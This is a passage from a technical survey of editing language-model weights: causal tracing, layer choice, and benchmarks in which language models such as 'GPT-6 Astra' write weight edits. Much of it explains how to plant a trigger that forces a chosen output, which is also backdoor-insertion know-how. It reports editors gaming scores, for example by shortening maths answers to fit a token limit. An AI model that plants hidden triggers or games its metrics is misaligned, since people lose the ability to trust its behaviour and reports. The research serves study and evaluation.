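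Editors rarely need to build a previous-token head, because trained models already have them. ROME depends on this, since the key it reads at "Needle" already reflects "Space". Phrases are still harder than single words. The best language model tested by Moreira and Lumburovska scored 98 out of 100 on single-word triggers and 57 on two-word phrases. But Yao (2026), in *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?*, reached 78 on three of the phrase tasks with a fixed formula. The version of that formula supplied to language models as a tool writes only feed-forward weights. If the formula on its own also writes only those weights, the edited models' existing heads were already delivering the first word in a usable form.

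### Heads written from scratch

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) shows that every part of an attention head can be written by hand if one also controls the rest of the model. Tracr is a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights without training. A "select" instruction, which specifies the positions each position should read, becomes the query and key matrices. An "aggregate" instruction, which averages some quantity over those positions, becomes the value and output matrices.

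One Tracr program computes what fraction of the letters so far are "x". A feed-forward layer marks each "x" with a 1, and an attention head averages the marks by attending equally to all the text so far. For "xacx" the results are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The program relies on the same dilution that weakens a trigger in a long text. Programs that read particular positions need a special token at the start of the text, because Tracr requires one for arbitrary attention patterns.

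Tracr's compiled models are much tidier than trained ones. They omit layer normalisation and reserve separate directions of the residual stream for each variable, so no component disturbs another. In a trained model, thousands of neurons and many heads share those directions. The compiled models therefore show that attention weights can express exact triggers, but not how easy it is to add a trigger to an existing model. Language models now write small networks in a similar way, but the networks that Goworek and colleagues tested play games such as Breakout and have no attention heads.

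### Rotary positions and shared keys

Most current language models use rotary position encoding, which complicates any edit to queries and keys. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The match score between two tokens therefore depends on the distance $m$ between them. A pair that adds 8 to the score at distance zero adds $8\cos(m\theta)$ at distance $m$, where $\theta$ is the pair's rotation per token.

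For a fast pair with $\theta = 1$ radian, the contribution is 4.3 points at distance 1, −3.3 at distance 2 and −7.9 at distance 3, so the edit would increase attention to "ladder" at some distances and reduce it at others. A slow pair with $\theta = 0.0001$ still contributes almost 8 points at a distance of 1,000 tokens, but only 4.3 at 10,000. That drop would cut the trigger's share of attention among 9,999 other tokens from 23% to less than 1%. An edit meant to find "ladder" anywhere should use the slowest pairs. To read only the previous word, an edit needs several faster pairs whose peaks coincide at distance 1.

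A second difficulty is grouped-query attention, which many models use to save memory by having several heads share one set of keys and values. Qwen2.5-0.5B has 14 heads but only two sets, so an edit to one set of keys changes the scores in seven heads. Each head has its own queries, so the editor can limit the effect to one head by setting the query's new coordinate to zero in the other six. This works only if repurposing the coordinate doesn't harm any of the seven heads. An edit to the values also affects all seven, but an edit to the output matrix can be limited to one head because each head has its own block of that matrix.

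### A query-key edit in a trained model

There are few published tests of query-key edits. The clearest is in *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?* (Zhang, Wang and Lin, 2026), where GPT-6 Astra was given the weights of FastWAM, a model that controls a simulated robot arm and reads its instructions through attention. Some instructions ended in technical labels such as "view 0 0 100 2 354 initstate 0". On 210 tasks, these labels cut FastWAM's success rate from 70.0% to 48.6%.

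Astra tried to make the attention heads ignore the labels. It compared the average activations for 24 instructions with and without labels, and removed from the difference anything that also occurred in ordinary instructions and their paraphrases. The resulting direction $u$ went into a neuron with a threshold:

$$g(x) = \tfrac{1}{32}\,\text{GELU}\big(32\,(u\cdot x - 1)\big).$$

The function $g(x)$ is close to zero when $u\cdot x$ is below 1 and close to $u\cdot x - 1$ when it is above 1. In each of 1,440 heads, Astra repurposed a coordinate that the head barely used. It set the query there to a constant and the key to $-64\,g(x)$, so the more a token resembled a label, the lower its attention score. With the sign reversed, the same construction would draw attention to a trigger.

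The edit raised success on labelled instructions from 334 to 359 out of 700 tasks, with 43 gained and 18 lost (p = 0.002). It then failed a check that it preserved behaviour on paraphrased instructions, and Astra withdrew it. FastWAM normalises queries and keys, so enlarging one coordinate shrinks the others, and the edit did not simply add to the attention scores. In three follow-up sessions, Astra twice returned the original weights and once kept an edit to a value matrix, which raised success from 336 to 341 out of 700, a difference well within chance.

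Zhang and colleagues suggest that ignoring the labels was not enough because the text encoder had already mixed information from them into the vectors of the other words, where the heads still read it. The same difficulty applies to any attempt to switch off a trigger by hiding it from later attention.

In the same study, an edit that left attention untouched was more successful. In another robot model, $\pi_{0.5}$, Astra changed 65 rows of the table that assigns each token its initial vector, moving the vectors of words such as "cooker" towards that of "stove". Success on 765 paraphrased instructions rose from 86.3% to 92.0%, and none of the 430 instructions without an edited token changed its outcome. An input uses the edited rows only if it contains those tokens, so an edit to a single-token trigger takes effect exactly when the trigger appears. However, the edit changes the word's vector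 in every sentence that contains the word.

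## Which layer should be edited?

ROME edits a layer chosen by causal tracing, an experiment meant to find the activations through which a model recalls a fact. Causal tracing helped find a region where edits work, but its results barely predict which layer is best to edit for a given fact.

### Causal tracing step by step

Causal tracing runs the model three times on one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

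1. The clean run uses the prompt as it stands. The experimenter records every activation and the probability of "Seattle".
2. The corrupted run adds random noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. The restoration run uses the same noise but overwrites one activation, at one layer and one token, with its value from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual.

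If "Seattle" recovers, the restored activation carried information that the model needed for its answer. One can express the recovery as a fraction of the loss:

$$\frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one activation raised the probability to 0.462, the effect would be 0.5.

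Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. Noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token recovered up to 8.7 percentage points, at layer 15 of 48. Restoring it at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had a large effect, as expected, because the model is about to answer there.

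"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" then restored the outputs of only one type of layer, either feed-forward or attention. Restoring a single layer's output made almost no difference, so the experiment restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, the feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs 1.6. ROME therefore edits a middle feed-forward layer at that token, although restoring ten layers together could identify only a broad band, not one exact layer.

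A further test froze the feed-forward outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring the residual stream in a low layer then no longer helped, but restoring it in a higher layer still did. The information in the low layers therefore had to pass through the middle feed-forward layers before it was useful.

Some facts didn't fit the pattern. For "Mitsubishi Electric" the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", and for "Windows Media Player" it was "Windows".

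Meng and colleagues tested the theory by applying ROME at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and generalised best at layer 18, which is within the range of layers that tracing had identified.

### Tracing and editing come apart

That check compared averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing a particular fact shows where to edit that fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and edited each one separately at nine of the model's 28 layers. For every fact and layer, they compared the tracing effect with the edit's success, measured as the share of the possible gain in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved.

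The tracing effect was a poor predictor of where edits to GPT-J would succeed, although it should be a good one if edits work by overwriting a stored fact. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. Many facts traced to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits to layers 4 to 9 could change them.

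Much of the variation behind the 94.7% figure probably comes from the last layer, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every other tested layer. That left little for tracing to explain. But tracing also added little on paraphrases, a harder measure, where the choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variation and adding tracing raised this to 30.3%. The conclusion also held for fine-tuning, for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset and for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Tracing helped most in an artificial task that copied its own set-up, where the edit had to force the right answer despite a noisy subject, but it explained only another 3.2% of the variation.

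This may happen because the residual stream is additive. Suppose "Seattle" leads "Paris" by 6 points, with 4 coming from layer 5 and 2 from layer 8. Tracing will identify layer 5 as the most important. But an edit that adds 8 points to "Paris" puts it ahead by 2 whether the edit is made at layer 5, 8 or 12, provided that later layers pass the change on. Hase and colleagues propose much the same explanation, that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle feed-forward layers could store any fact.

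Tracing is even less useful for an arbitrary association. It needs a correct answer to restore, and an unedited model has no link between "ladder" and "violin". Tracing known facts about ladders would at most show where the model processes the word "ladder".

### Later tests of the link

Some later results are more favourable to tracing. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that the layers and words with larger tracing effects also gave better and more specific edits. In the part of the model that handles text, the best results came from the subject's last word at layers 8, 10 and 12. This again compares averages across a few settings, so it is compatible with the fact-by-fact result.

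Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tested models that fill in blanked-out tokens instead of writing from left to right. They moved a four-layer edit through each model and compared its success with the tracing effects. Across layers, edit success closely followed the tracing effects in LLaDA (rank correlation 0.98) but much less closely in Dream (0.33), because edits to Dream still worked in later layers where the tracing effects had faded. An editor can't know in advance whether tracing effects will predict where edits work in a given model, and Park and Jo chose their layers by trial edits.

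The search doesn't have to be repeated for every fact. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for a whole dataset. On zsRE, the single layer scored 99.9% in GPT-2 XL and the individually chosen layers 100%. On WikiBio, a set of biographical texts, the single layer scored 82.6%, the individually chosen layers 89.0% and the layer chosen by tracing 68.9%. Each token was scored with the earlier tokens supplied, so the scores are useful mainly for comparing layers.

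Datta and colleagues also offer a cheaper way to find the layer. For each layer $L$ they compute

$$\phi_L = \sum_i \nabla_{\theta_L}\ell(\text{old answer}_i)\cdot\nabla_{\theta_L}\ell(\text{new answer}_i),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on an answer and $\theta_L$ are the layer's weights. The score is high when small changes to the layer strongly affect both answers and the two gradients point in similar directions. This was 30 to 60 times faster than trying every layer. Across editing methods and datasets in GPT-2 XL, its combined score beat tracing by an average of only 1.9%, so tracing often finds an acceptable layer, just not reliably the best one.

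### What changes with depth

An edit to a layer's feed-forward weights can act only on a trigger that is already recognisable at that layer. This limits how early in the network an edit for a multi-token trigger such as "Space Needle" can work.

The edited layer also can't be too late in the model if the trigger comes before the end of the prompt. ROME relies on attention in later layers to carry its change forward from "Needle", and no attention follows the last feed-forward layer. A change made there at "Needle" therefore can't affect the word after "The Space Needle is in the city of". This probably explains why ROME did so much worse in GPT-J's last layer.

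Between these limits, an earlier edit leaves more layers that can use the new information. Benz and colleagues edited layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B to make the model name Berlin as the capital of Madagascar, and "Berlin" became the top candidate only at layer 23. The layers in between can help apply the new fact to the question, but they can also distort the fact.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, measured how much an injected vector changes on its way through a model. They added concept vectors at layer 28 of a 42-layer Gemma 2 model that they had fine-tuned to report such injections. By the last layer, the change in the residual stream had a cosine similarity of only 0.44 to the original vector. A fitted linear map with a constant offset predicted the change with a similarity of 0.85, so the distortion was fairly regular. A vector copied from the "violin" column of the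 unembedding matrix is therefore a natural choice near the end of a model but a risky one earlier. ROME avoids this problem by searching for a vector that produces the right final output.

Editing early layers can also disturb more of what the model associates with the subject. Hase and colleagues had the unedited GPT-J write short descriptions of each subject, then measured how much an edit raised the model's perplexity on them. Edits to later layers generally raised perplexity less, the opposite of the trend on their other measures.

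A late edit is more predictable because little computation follows it. If "ladder" is the last word of the prompt, a vector added by the final feed-forward layer is only rescaled and multiplied by the unembedding matrix, so the editor can calculate its effect on the logit for "violin" in advance. The final feed-forward layer is therefore the simplest place to edit when the target is a single token immediately after the trigger.

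The drawback of editing the last layer is that no later layer can use the change. Suppose a model is edited to place the Space Needle in Paris, then has to name the country where it stands. An edit to an earlier layer might let later layers get from "Paris" to "France", but a last-layer edit that makes "Paris" more likely doesn't make "France" more likely. If the model writes "Paris" first, the word becomes part of its input and can be used in the next step. When Meng and colleagues edited late attention modules, the models repeated the new answer on the edited prompt but generalised poorly.

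The best layer also depends on what one measures. Datta and colleagues used a corrected version of ROME on up to five datasets, and the ranges below cover the best layer on each. Layer numbers start at 0:

| Measure | GPT-2 XL (48 layers) | Llama 2 7B (32 layers) | Gemma 3 12B (48 layers) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edited prompt | 15–19 | 4–19 | 13–35 |
| Paraphrases | 17–18 | 6–15 | 40 |
| Unrelated outputs unchanged | 47 | 2–30 | 0–46 |
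| Questions that build on the edit | 1–29 | 3–16 | 0–42 |

The GPT-2 XL results fit the argument for editing middle layers well, but Gemma handled paraphrases best after an edit at layer 40, so a late edit doesn't always generalise badly. The ranges are wide partly because some layers performed almost equally well.

Layer 47 probably scores highest in the third row because edits there fail. It is GPT-2 XL's last layer, where a change at the subject usually can't affect the answer, and an edit that does nothing leaves unrelated outputs unchanged. Park and Jo similarly left this measure out of their layer search because the layers that scored highest on it tended to produce edits that were too weak.

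### Does the best layer transfer between models?

Neither the layer number nor the relative depth carries over reliably. These layers all come from trial edits, by Meng and colleagues for GPT-2 XL and by Park and Jo for the rest:

| Model | Number of layers | Best layers | Relative depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 18 | 38% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 1–4 | 3–13% |
| LLaDA 8B | 32 | 4–7 | 13–22% |
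| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 7–10 | 25–36% |
| Dream 7B | 28 | 4–7 | 14–25% |

The ranges for Llama and Qwen don't overlap. Dream started from Qwen2.5's weights and was trained further, but the two models' best ranges share only layer 7. Other recent papers also choose layers separately for each model, often still by tracing. *Moir* (2026) traced six models and found that, in Llama 3.1 8B, effects were strongest at layers 2 to 8 and peaked at layer 4. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) used tracing to choose layers 3 to 10 of Gemma 2 2B.

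Tracing can also point to different layers when the same fact is worded differently. In GPT-2 XL, Benz and colleagues traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and to layer 20 with a third wording. Their Elon Musk edit used layer 17, the default in their software, although tracing pointed to layer 7. Editing layer 7 gave similar results. These are single examples, but they fit the larger studies, in which tracing results are unstable and editing a layer other than the traced one often works.

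Editing a rule may require changing more than one layer. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced rules expressed as formulas, verbal descriptions and particular instances. In the Qwen and Llama models, formulas and descriptions had their strongest effects in earlier layers, and instances in middle layers. A layer that suits editing a formula could therefore be a poor choice for editing its instances.

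The safest way to choose a layer in a new model is to test a sample of edits at several depths. Datta and colleagues tested about a tenth of each dataset, and the layer they chose usually did nearly as well as the best layer on the remaining data. The test should use the wordings and output length that the edit has to handle, because edits at almost any middle layer may pass an easier test.

### Does a successful edit show where the model stores something?

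Meng and colleagues took the success of their middle-layer edits as evidence for their theory of where facts are stored. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows how weak such evidence can be. Wang and Veitch tried to make a 7-billion-weight model more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, chosen because their activations best separated true answers from false ones. With simple steering vectors, editing these heads worked much better than editing random ones, which seemed to show that the chosen heads had a special role in truthfulness.

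Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. The chosen heads now did about as well as an edit spread over the whole model, but random sets of 16 heads often did too. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five matched the whole-model edit, though none of the five separated true from false answers well. The chosen heads had done better earlier because the simple vectors suited them better. This experiment concerned a broad tendency in one model, so it doesn't prove that any head can hold an exact trigger.

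*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) extends the argument to facts. In its experiments, copying a feed-forward layer's activation from one prompt into another along one carefully chosen direction changed the model's answer, but copying the layer's entire activation removed the effect. If the layer had supplied the fact, copying everything should have worked too. The paper also shows that such a one-direction change is approximately equivalent to a rank-one weight edit. It therefore predicts that a working fact edit exists in any feed-forward layer between two parts of the model that pass the relevant information along, whether or not that layer recalls the fact.

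Removing a layer's contribution is a better test of whether the model uses that layer. Park and Jo set the feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token to zero, ten layers at a time, and measured how far the right answer's probability fell. The results closely matched tracing, with rank correlations of 0.95 in LLaDA and 0.98 in Dream. This is good evidence that those layers take part in recalling facts, but in Dream the test still did not identify the best layers to edit.

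## How well do language models write such edits?

GPT-6 Astra itself chose the direction, layers and strength of the loop repair. Takehi and colleagues call this weight-space programming, in which a general-purpose language model (the editor) studies another network's weights and rewrites them. The best editors can now make one word trigger another almost perfectly. They are less reliable when the trigger is a phrase or a category of words, and they do best when they can run the network they are editing and test candidate edits.

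### What the editor has to work with

The editor usually gets a Python session that holds the smaller model's weights, where it can multiply matrices, decompose them and solve linear equations. It can also run the model on inputs of its choice, up to a fixed number of forward passes. Skianis and Likas gave their editors sixteen examples and at most fifty runs. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026) also allowed fifty runs, but it barred changes to the token embeddings, the final normalisation and the matrix that produces the logits.

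Editors are not allowed to compute gradients, which rules out ROME's use of gradient descent to find a value vector. Most other methods are still available, because averaging activations, inverting a covariance matrix and writing a neuron by hand need only forward passes and algebra.

In OpenWSP, Moreira and Lumburovska's benchmark, a trigger task allows only 25 requests, but each can return up to 512 generated texts. An editor could therefore look at up to 12,800 outputs before submitting anything.

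### Words, phrases and categories

Fourteen of OpenWSP's 152 tasks require a forced output. Each starts from an ordinary public model with at most 1.7 billion weights. The benchmark first shuffles the model's neurons and attention heads, which leaves its outputs unchanged but stops the editor from matching the model against a public copy.

The score is the product of three terms, for hits, false hits and loss on ordinary text, so an edit that gets 0.9 on each scores 73 out of 100. The "harder words" in the table below are tasks with several word pairs, with edits in late layers, or with a whole category of words as the trigger:

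| Editor | Single words | Harder words | Two-word phrases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.4 | 44.7 | 56.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.2 | 60.1 | 6.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 64.4 | 26.2 | 9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 52.8 | 49.3 | 46.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43.3 | 12.2 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, thinking on | 15.5 | 6.2 | 3.3 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 13.7 | 1.1 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
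| Qwen3.8-27B, thinking off | 8.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 7.7 | 17.9 | 2.3 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Sol's lead on single words is clear, but the ranking in the other columns is uncertain. Each editor ran each version of a task once, and the phrase column averages six runs, so one run can change that average by up to 17 points. Haiku's scores also underestimate its skill, because its provider's safety filter stopped 11 of its 31 edit runs and each counted as zero.

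The weaker editors failed in different ways. Across the edit and skill tasks, Haiku returned the model unedited in 67% of the runs that the filter did not stop. MiniMax changed the weights in 98% of its runs, but 84% of its edits scored zero.

Every trigger task has two versions, one that allows forward passes through the model being edited and one that provides only its weights. The table averages the two. With forward passes, Sol's average over the fourteen tasks rose from 55.0 to 77.9. Sonnet's rose from 25.4 to 74.7, nearly matching Sol's.

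They made little difference to Sol's score on single words. It averaged 98.4 over both versions, so it must have scored at least 96.8 from the weights alone. Almost all of its gain therefore came from the other nine tasks, where its average rose from about 31 to about 66.

A likely reason is that the two vectors needed for a single-word association can be looked up, the one for "ladder" in the embedding table and the one for "violin" in the unembedding matrix. For "red ladder", the editor needs to find what attention has carried from "red" to "ladder". One forward pass records this directly, but working it out from the weights means computing part of the model by hand, and OpenWSP's rules don't allow editors to rebuild the forward computation in Python.

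### Design or trial and error?

OpenWSP also tests how editors arrive at an edit. On four skills (following format instructions, writing database queries in SQL, calling tools and playing tic-tac-toe), it repeated the task under stricter rules. A score of 0 means no better than the unedited model, and 100 is perfect:

| Rules | Forward passes | Sol | Opus | Sonnet | Terra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
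| Anything except gradients | 50 | 73.4 | 48.9 | 46.0 | 26.8 |
| Search over candidate edits | 50 | 72.2 | 69.0 | 50.1 | 38.5 |
| One step, computed from activations | 25 | 44.3 | 11.4 | 38.1 | 11.9 |
| Design by reasoning about the weights | 10 | 37.2 | 14.6 | 6.6 | 0.4 |

Moreira and Lumburovska conclude that the strongest editors succeed mainly by testing candidates. The table supports this conclusion, but the editors that had to design edits by hand also had a fifth as many forward passes, so some of the gap may come from having less information. The size of the gap is only a rough estimate because there were four tasks with one run of each.

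None of these restricted tasks involved a trigger. On the trigger tasks, forward passes helped a great deal, but an editor can use a pass to record the activations for "red ladder" or to test an edit. The scores do not separate the effects of these two uses.

Some successful edits changed very few weights. Sol raised a 360-million-weight model's accuracy on SQL questions from 34% to 97% by changing about 940 weights, or 0.00026% of the total. Sol, Opus and Sonnet also each scored at least 95 on teaching a model a set of fictional facts, tested with both direct and paraphrased questions.

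### Repairs and impossible requests

A second benchmark is less encouraging. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, set 42 tasks on networks with between 2,000 and 7 billion weights. Their score starts from $G$, the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieves, and shrinks with its costs:

$$S = G\,e^{-2.23D}\,(1-0.1u)(1-0.1c).$$

$D$ is the loss of performance on other benchmarks, $u$ is the size of the edit, and $c$ is the share of the computing budget used. Suppose an edit achieves 60% of the possible gain, lowers performance on other benchmarks by 10%, and uses half of the allowed edit size and half of the computing budget. Its score is $0.6 \times 0.8 \times 0.95 \times 0.95$, or 0.43. Damage to the rest of the model therefore lowers the score far more than a large edit does.

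| Editor | Repairing a network | Telling impossible edits from hard ones | Writing a network from scratch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.571 (9 of 13 tasks) | 0.260 | 0.863 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.404 | 0.492 | 0.829 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.381 | 0.500 | 0.569 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.300 | 0.491 | 0.369 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.187 | 0.181 | 0.000 |

The repairs include stopping repetitive loops, reducing flattery and correcting controllers that fail at a physical task. Sol skipped the four tasks on reasoning loops, so its figure is not comparable with the rest. Those tasks were hard. Opus scored above zero on three of them, Sonnet on one, and the other two editors on none.

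No editor's repair of a language model came close to a repair fitted with gradients. This comparison is demanding because, for half of the 42 tasks, the known solution uses something the editor doesn't have, such as gradients. A low score on one of these tasks may mean that nobody could do much better under the same rules.

For the second column, Marasini and colleagues mixed two kinds of request. Some required the editor to remove an obstacle to something the model could already do. Others required knowledge the model had never learned, and the editor was supposed to refuse these. The three Claude models scored about 0.5, the score expected from guessing. Sol and DeepSeek scored lower, but they did not necessarily judge worse than chance, because a run scores zero if it ends without a valid submission or if an automatic audit flags it for a possible breach of the rules. Nobody has yet reviewed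 the flagged runs.

The test also draws too sharp a line between hard and impossible edits. The models had never learned the fictional facts in OpenWSP, yet the editors added them easily. WeightBench covers more complex knowledge and tightly limits the size of the edit, so the two results can both be right. But a model's never having learned something is a poor reason on its own for an editor to refuse, since linking "ladder" to "violin" is among the easiest edits and no unedited model makes that connection.

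### Compiling a program into weights

Editors in WeightBench wrote small networks from scratch much better than they repaired existing ones. A replication by Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute helps to explain why. They asked Astra to write, in one reply and without tools, all 20,486 weights of a network that plays Breakout, a game in which a paddle has to keep a ball in play. Its three networks scored 514, 550 and 307, compared with 517 in the original experiment. On two versions of the game with the board flipped, which exist nowhere else, its networks averaged 515, so Astra was not recalling a finished network from its training data.

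Unlike a trained network, Astra's network, as Takehi and colleagues released it, has only 815 nonzero weights, and some are as large as 1,000, which makes the neurons act as on/off switches. Two neurons track the ball's direction, four predict the column where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra each translated the weights back into Python, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions the researchers tested.

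Goworek and colleagues therefore describe the ability as compiling, because the editor designs a set of rules and then expresses them as weights. This works much less well when no short set of rules exists. For example, Astra's networks for recognising handwritten digits were right 49.6% of the time, compared with 82.0% for comparing each image with the average image of each digit and 96.7% for ordinary training.

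Forcing an output on a trigger is the same kind of task as Breakout. "If the last word is 'ladder', add this vector" is a one-line program that a neuron with a threshold can carry out. This fits OpenWSP's results, where single words were the easiest edit, while no editor scored above 26 at improving a base model's maths without a second model to copy from. The comparison is loose, though, because Astra wrote the game networks from scratch, whereas an edit to a language model has to work alongside what the model learned in training. The replication also took only three days, and most of its results come from one to five runs.

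### Do the editors understand the weights?

Takehi and colleagues claim that language models read and write weights "natively", and do so better than the performance of humans or conventional algorithms would suggest. One of their stronger examples is a network that drives a simulated car. The car had to back up before jumping a ramp, and it failed in all 256 recorded attempts. Astra read the network's 172,000 weights as plain text, along with a record of one failure, and changed 3.5% of the weights in a single try. The car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs.

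Goedecke thinks a capable human researcher could do everything in the study. In its best-known reading test, Astra looked only at a network's weights and named the game the network played. Three lines of Python turn the first layer of such a network into a heatmap of the board, and the heatmap for Breakout shows the paddle as a bar along the bottom row. Goedecke compares editing weights to writing machine code, which is impressive but seldom the best way to get a program. Honnibal adds that the editor read raw weights without tools only for networks of up to 172,000 weights. Every experiment on a language model used Python.

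*Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) sorts the experiments by the strength of their evidence. It treats the car repair and the loop repair as solid measurements, but the reading tests used only four games and three shapes. It also notes that a larger budget of forward passes did not always help. Astra's repair of the small Qwen model scored 49.0% on instruction following with 10 passes but 39.9% with 25. On the maths test, it scored 14.1% with 25 passes and 48.1% with 50. Each budget was run only once, so luck could explain much of this variation.

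Maier also complained that nobody had compared the written networks with the same strategy in ordinary code. Goworek and colleagues made that comparison, and every model's programs scored higher than its networks. Some earlier models could already write a strong Breakout program but not a strong network, so the new ability is translating a strategy into weights.

Two analyses also link the loop repair to known methods. ZhiW and colleagues describe it as activation steering, and Barry uses a linear program.

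*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a controlled test of whether Claude Opus 5.5 can read the weights of small image classifiers, supplied as text. One classifier had been trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, four of them vehicles and six animals. Ahmed moved the vehicles to different output positions. Claude still found that those four outputs belonged together, which requires analysing the last layer, but it named them according to the dataset's usual order and got every name wrong. Ahmed concludes that Claude combines accurate arithmetic on the outer layers with memories of familiar datasets. The study covers one language model and mostly single runs, and it did not test editing.

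Much of this dispute is about how surprising the results are, which matters little to someone who wants the model to output "violin" after "ladder". The editor's understanding of the mechanism does matter for untested inputs. For example, an editor that has found that its neuron responds only to the last token can predict that a longer sentence will make no difference. If it instead chose the edit because it did best in 25 trials, the only evidence is how the edit behaved in those trials.

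### A formula instead of a language model

Yao asked how much of the work needs a language model at all. His method runs the model on a few examples, records the activations that enter a layer as the columns of $X$, and writes the wanted changes in the layer's output as the columns of $R$. The weight edit is then

$$\Delta = R X^\top (XX^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}.$$

This is MEMIT's formula with a multiple of the identity matrix in place of the covariance of ordinary text. The examples can include texts without the trigger, for which the wanted change is zero. For example, a layer has two neurons, the trigger has activations $(1,1)$, the wanted push is 8 points and $\lambda = 0.1$. With the trigger as the only example, the edit adds 7.6 points to "violin" on the trigger and 3.8 points on an input with activations $(0,1)$. Adding that input as a second example, with a wanted push of zero, reduces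 these to 7.3 and 0.6 points, which removes most of the leakage and still gives "violin" the 7 points it needs on the trigger.

On the fourteen trigger tasks with forward passes, Yao's method averaged 86.5 and Sol averaged 77.9. Yao's method never scored zero, and it used five of the 25 passes. The fifteenth task was to improve a base model's maths, given the weights of its instruction-tuned version. Sol scored 44.9 on this task, while the overall averages imply that Yao's method scored only about 5. Yao's method still had the higher average over all fifteen tasks, at 81.1 to Sol's 75.7.

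Yao then offered the method as a tool to two open-weight language models and ran them on the same fifteen tasks:

| Editor | Writes its own code | Has standard algebra tools | Has Yao's method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi-K3.1 | 10.3 | 29.9 | 65.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.4 | 0.7 | 39.6 |

Both models improved greatly with the tool but still did worse than the method on its own, so the language model was the weak part of the combination in these two cases. A stronger editor such as Sol might use the tool better.

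Before using the formula, someone still has to recognise that the task is a word association, choose which examples to run and specify the output. OpenWSP's instructions supply most of this by naming the trigger and the target. The evidence favours the formula when the user already knows the trigger and the output, but Yao expects language models to remain useful for vaguer goals, such as designing a circuit or teaching a skill without examples.

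### When the search fits the test

An editor that tries many candidate edits is doing a kind of training and can overfit. Hennara and colleagues read the logs of all twelve of Claude's editing runs and found that Claude computed each edit in closed form, with no training loop, but tried twelve versions on English documents and about 50 settings on Arabic handwriting.

Picking the best of many noisy results makes the winner look better than it is. If twelve versions are equally good and each measurement has a standard error of 0.05, the best-looking one will appear about 0.08 better than it is. Errors of that size were common, since tests on eight sampled pairs of outputs had standard errors of 0.03 to 0.13. With 64 pairs and greedy decoding, the standard error was 0.002. The gain for English handwriting, which had the larger tests, held up on new practice items, at 0.013 compared with 0.016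 during development. The gain in maths fell from 0.078 to 0.043.

The maths edit then failed on a different set of questions, where accuracy fell from 24.8% to 17.1%. The main problem was the practice score, not noise. Answers were limited to 256 tokens, and about two-thirds of the unedited model's answers reached that limit, so the score mostly rewarded finishing in time. Claude's edit shortened the answers, which removed reasoning that the harder questions needed. Hennara and colleagues propose that a person should approve the goal before the editor starts searching and should run the final test, though they have not tried this.

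*What Does Weight-Space Programming Add to Diffusion Editing?* (2026) found a similar effect in models that generate images. Programs that Astra wrote in one attempt seemed to edit new scenes more successfully than a conventional baseline. When language models rewrote their programs to raise an automatic score, the score rose but the real gain over the baseline disappeared. The score measured how well a picture matched the target words, and it could rise even if the picture didn't contain the subject of the edit.

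An editor can take the same shortcut with a word association by making "violin" more likely everywhere. OpenWSP's score penalises false hits, but only those that occur in its hidden test.

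## Does the forced output hold when the wording changes?

The forced output often fails when the wording changes. A gate fitted to one prompt format can miss the same request in another. A model that begins with the right words can go wrong when it writes freely or after a longer text. After an edit to a fact, the model may state the new fact but still reason from the old one. Passing a test for one of these failures is little evidence that the model will avoid the others.

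### Edits that respond to a format

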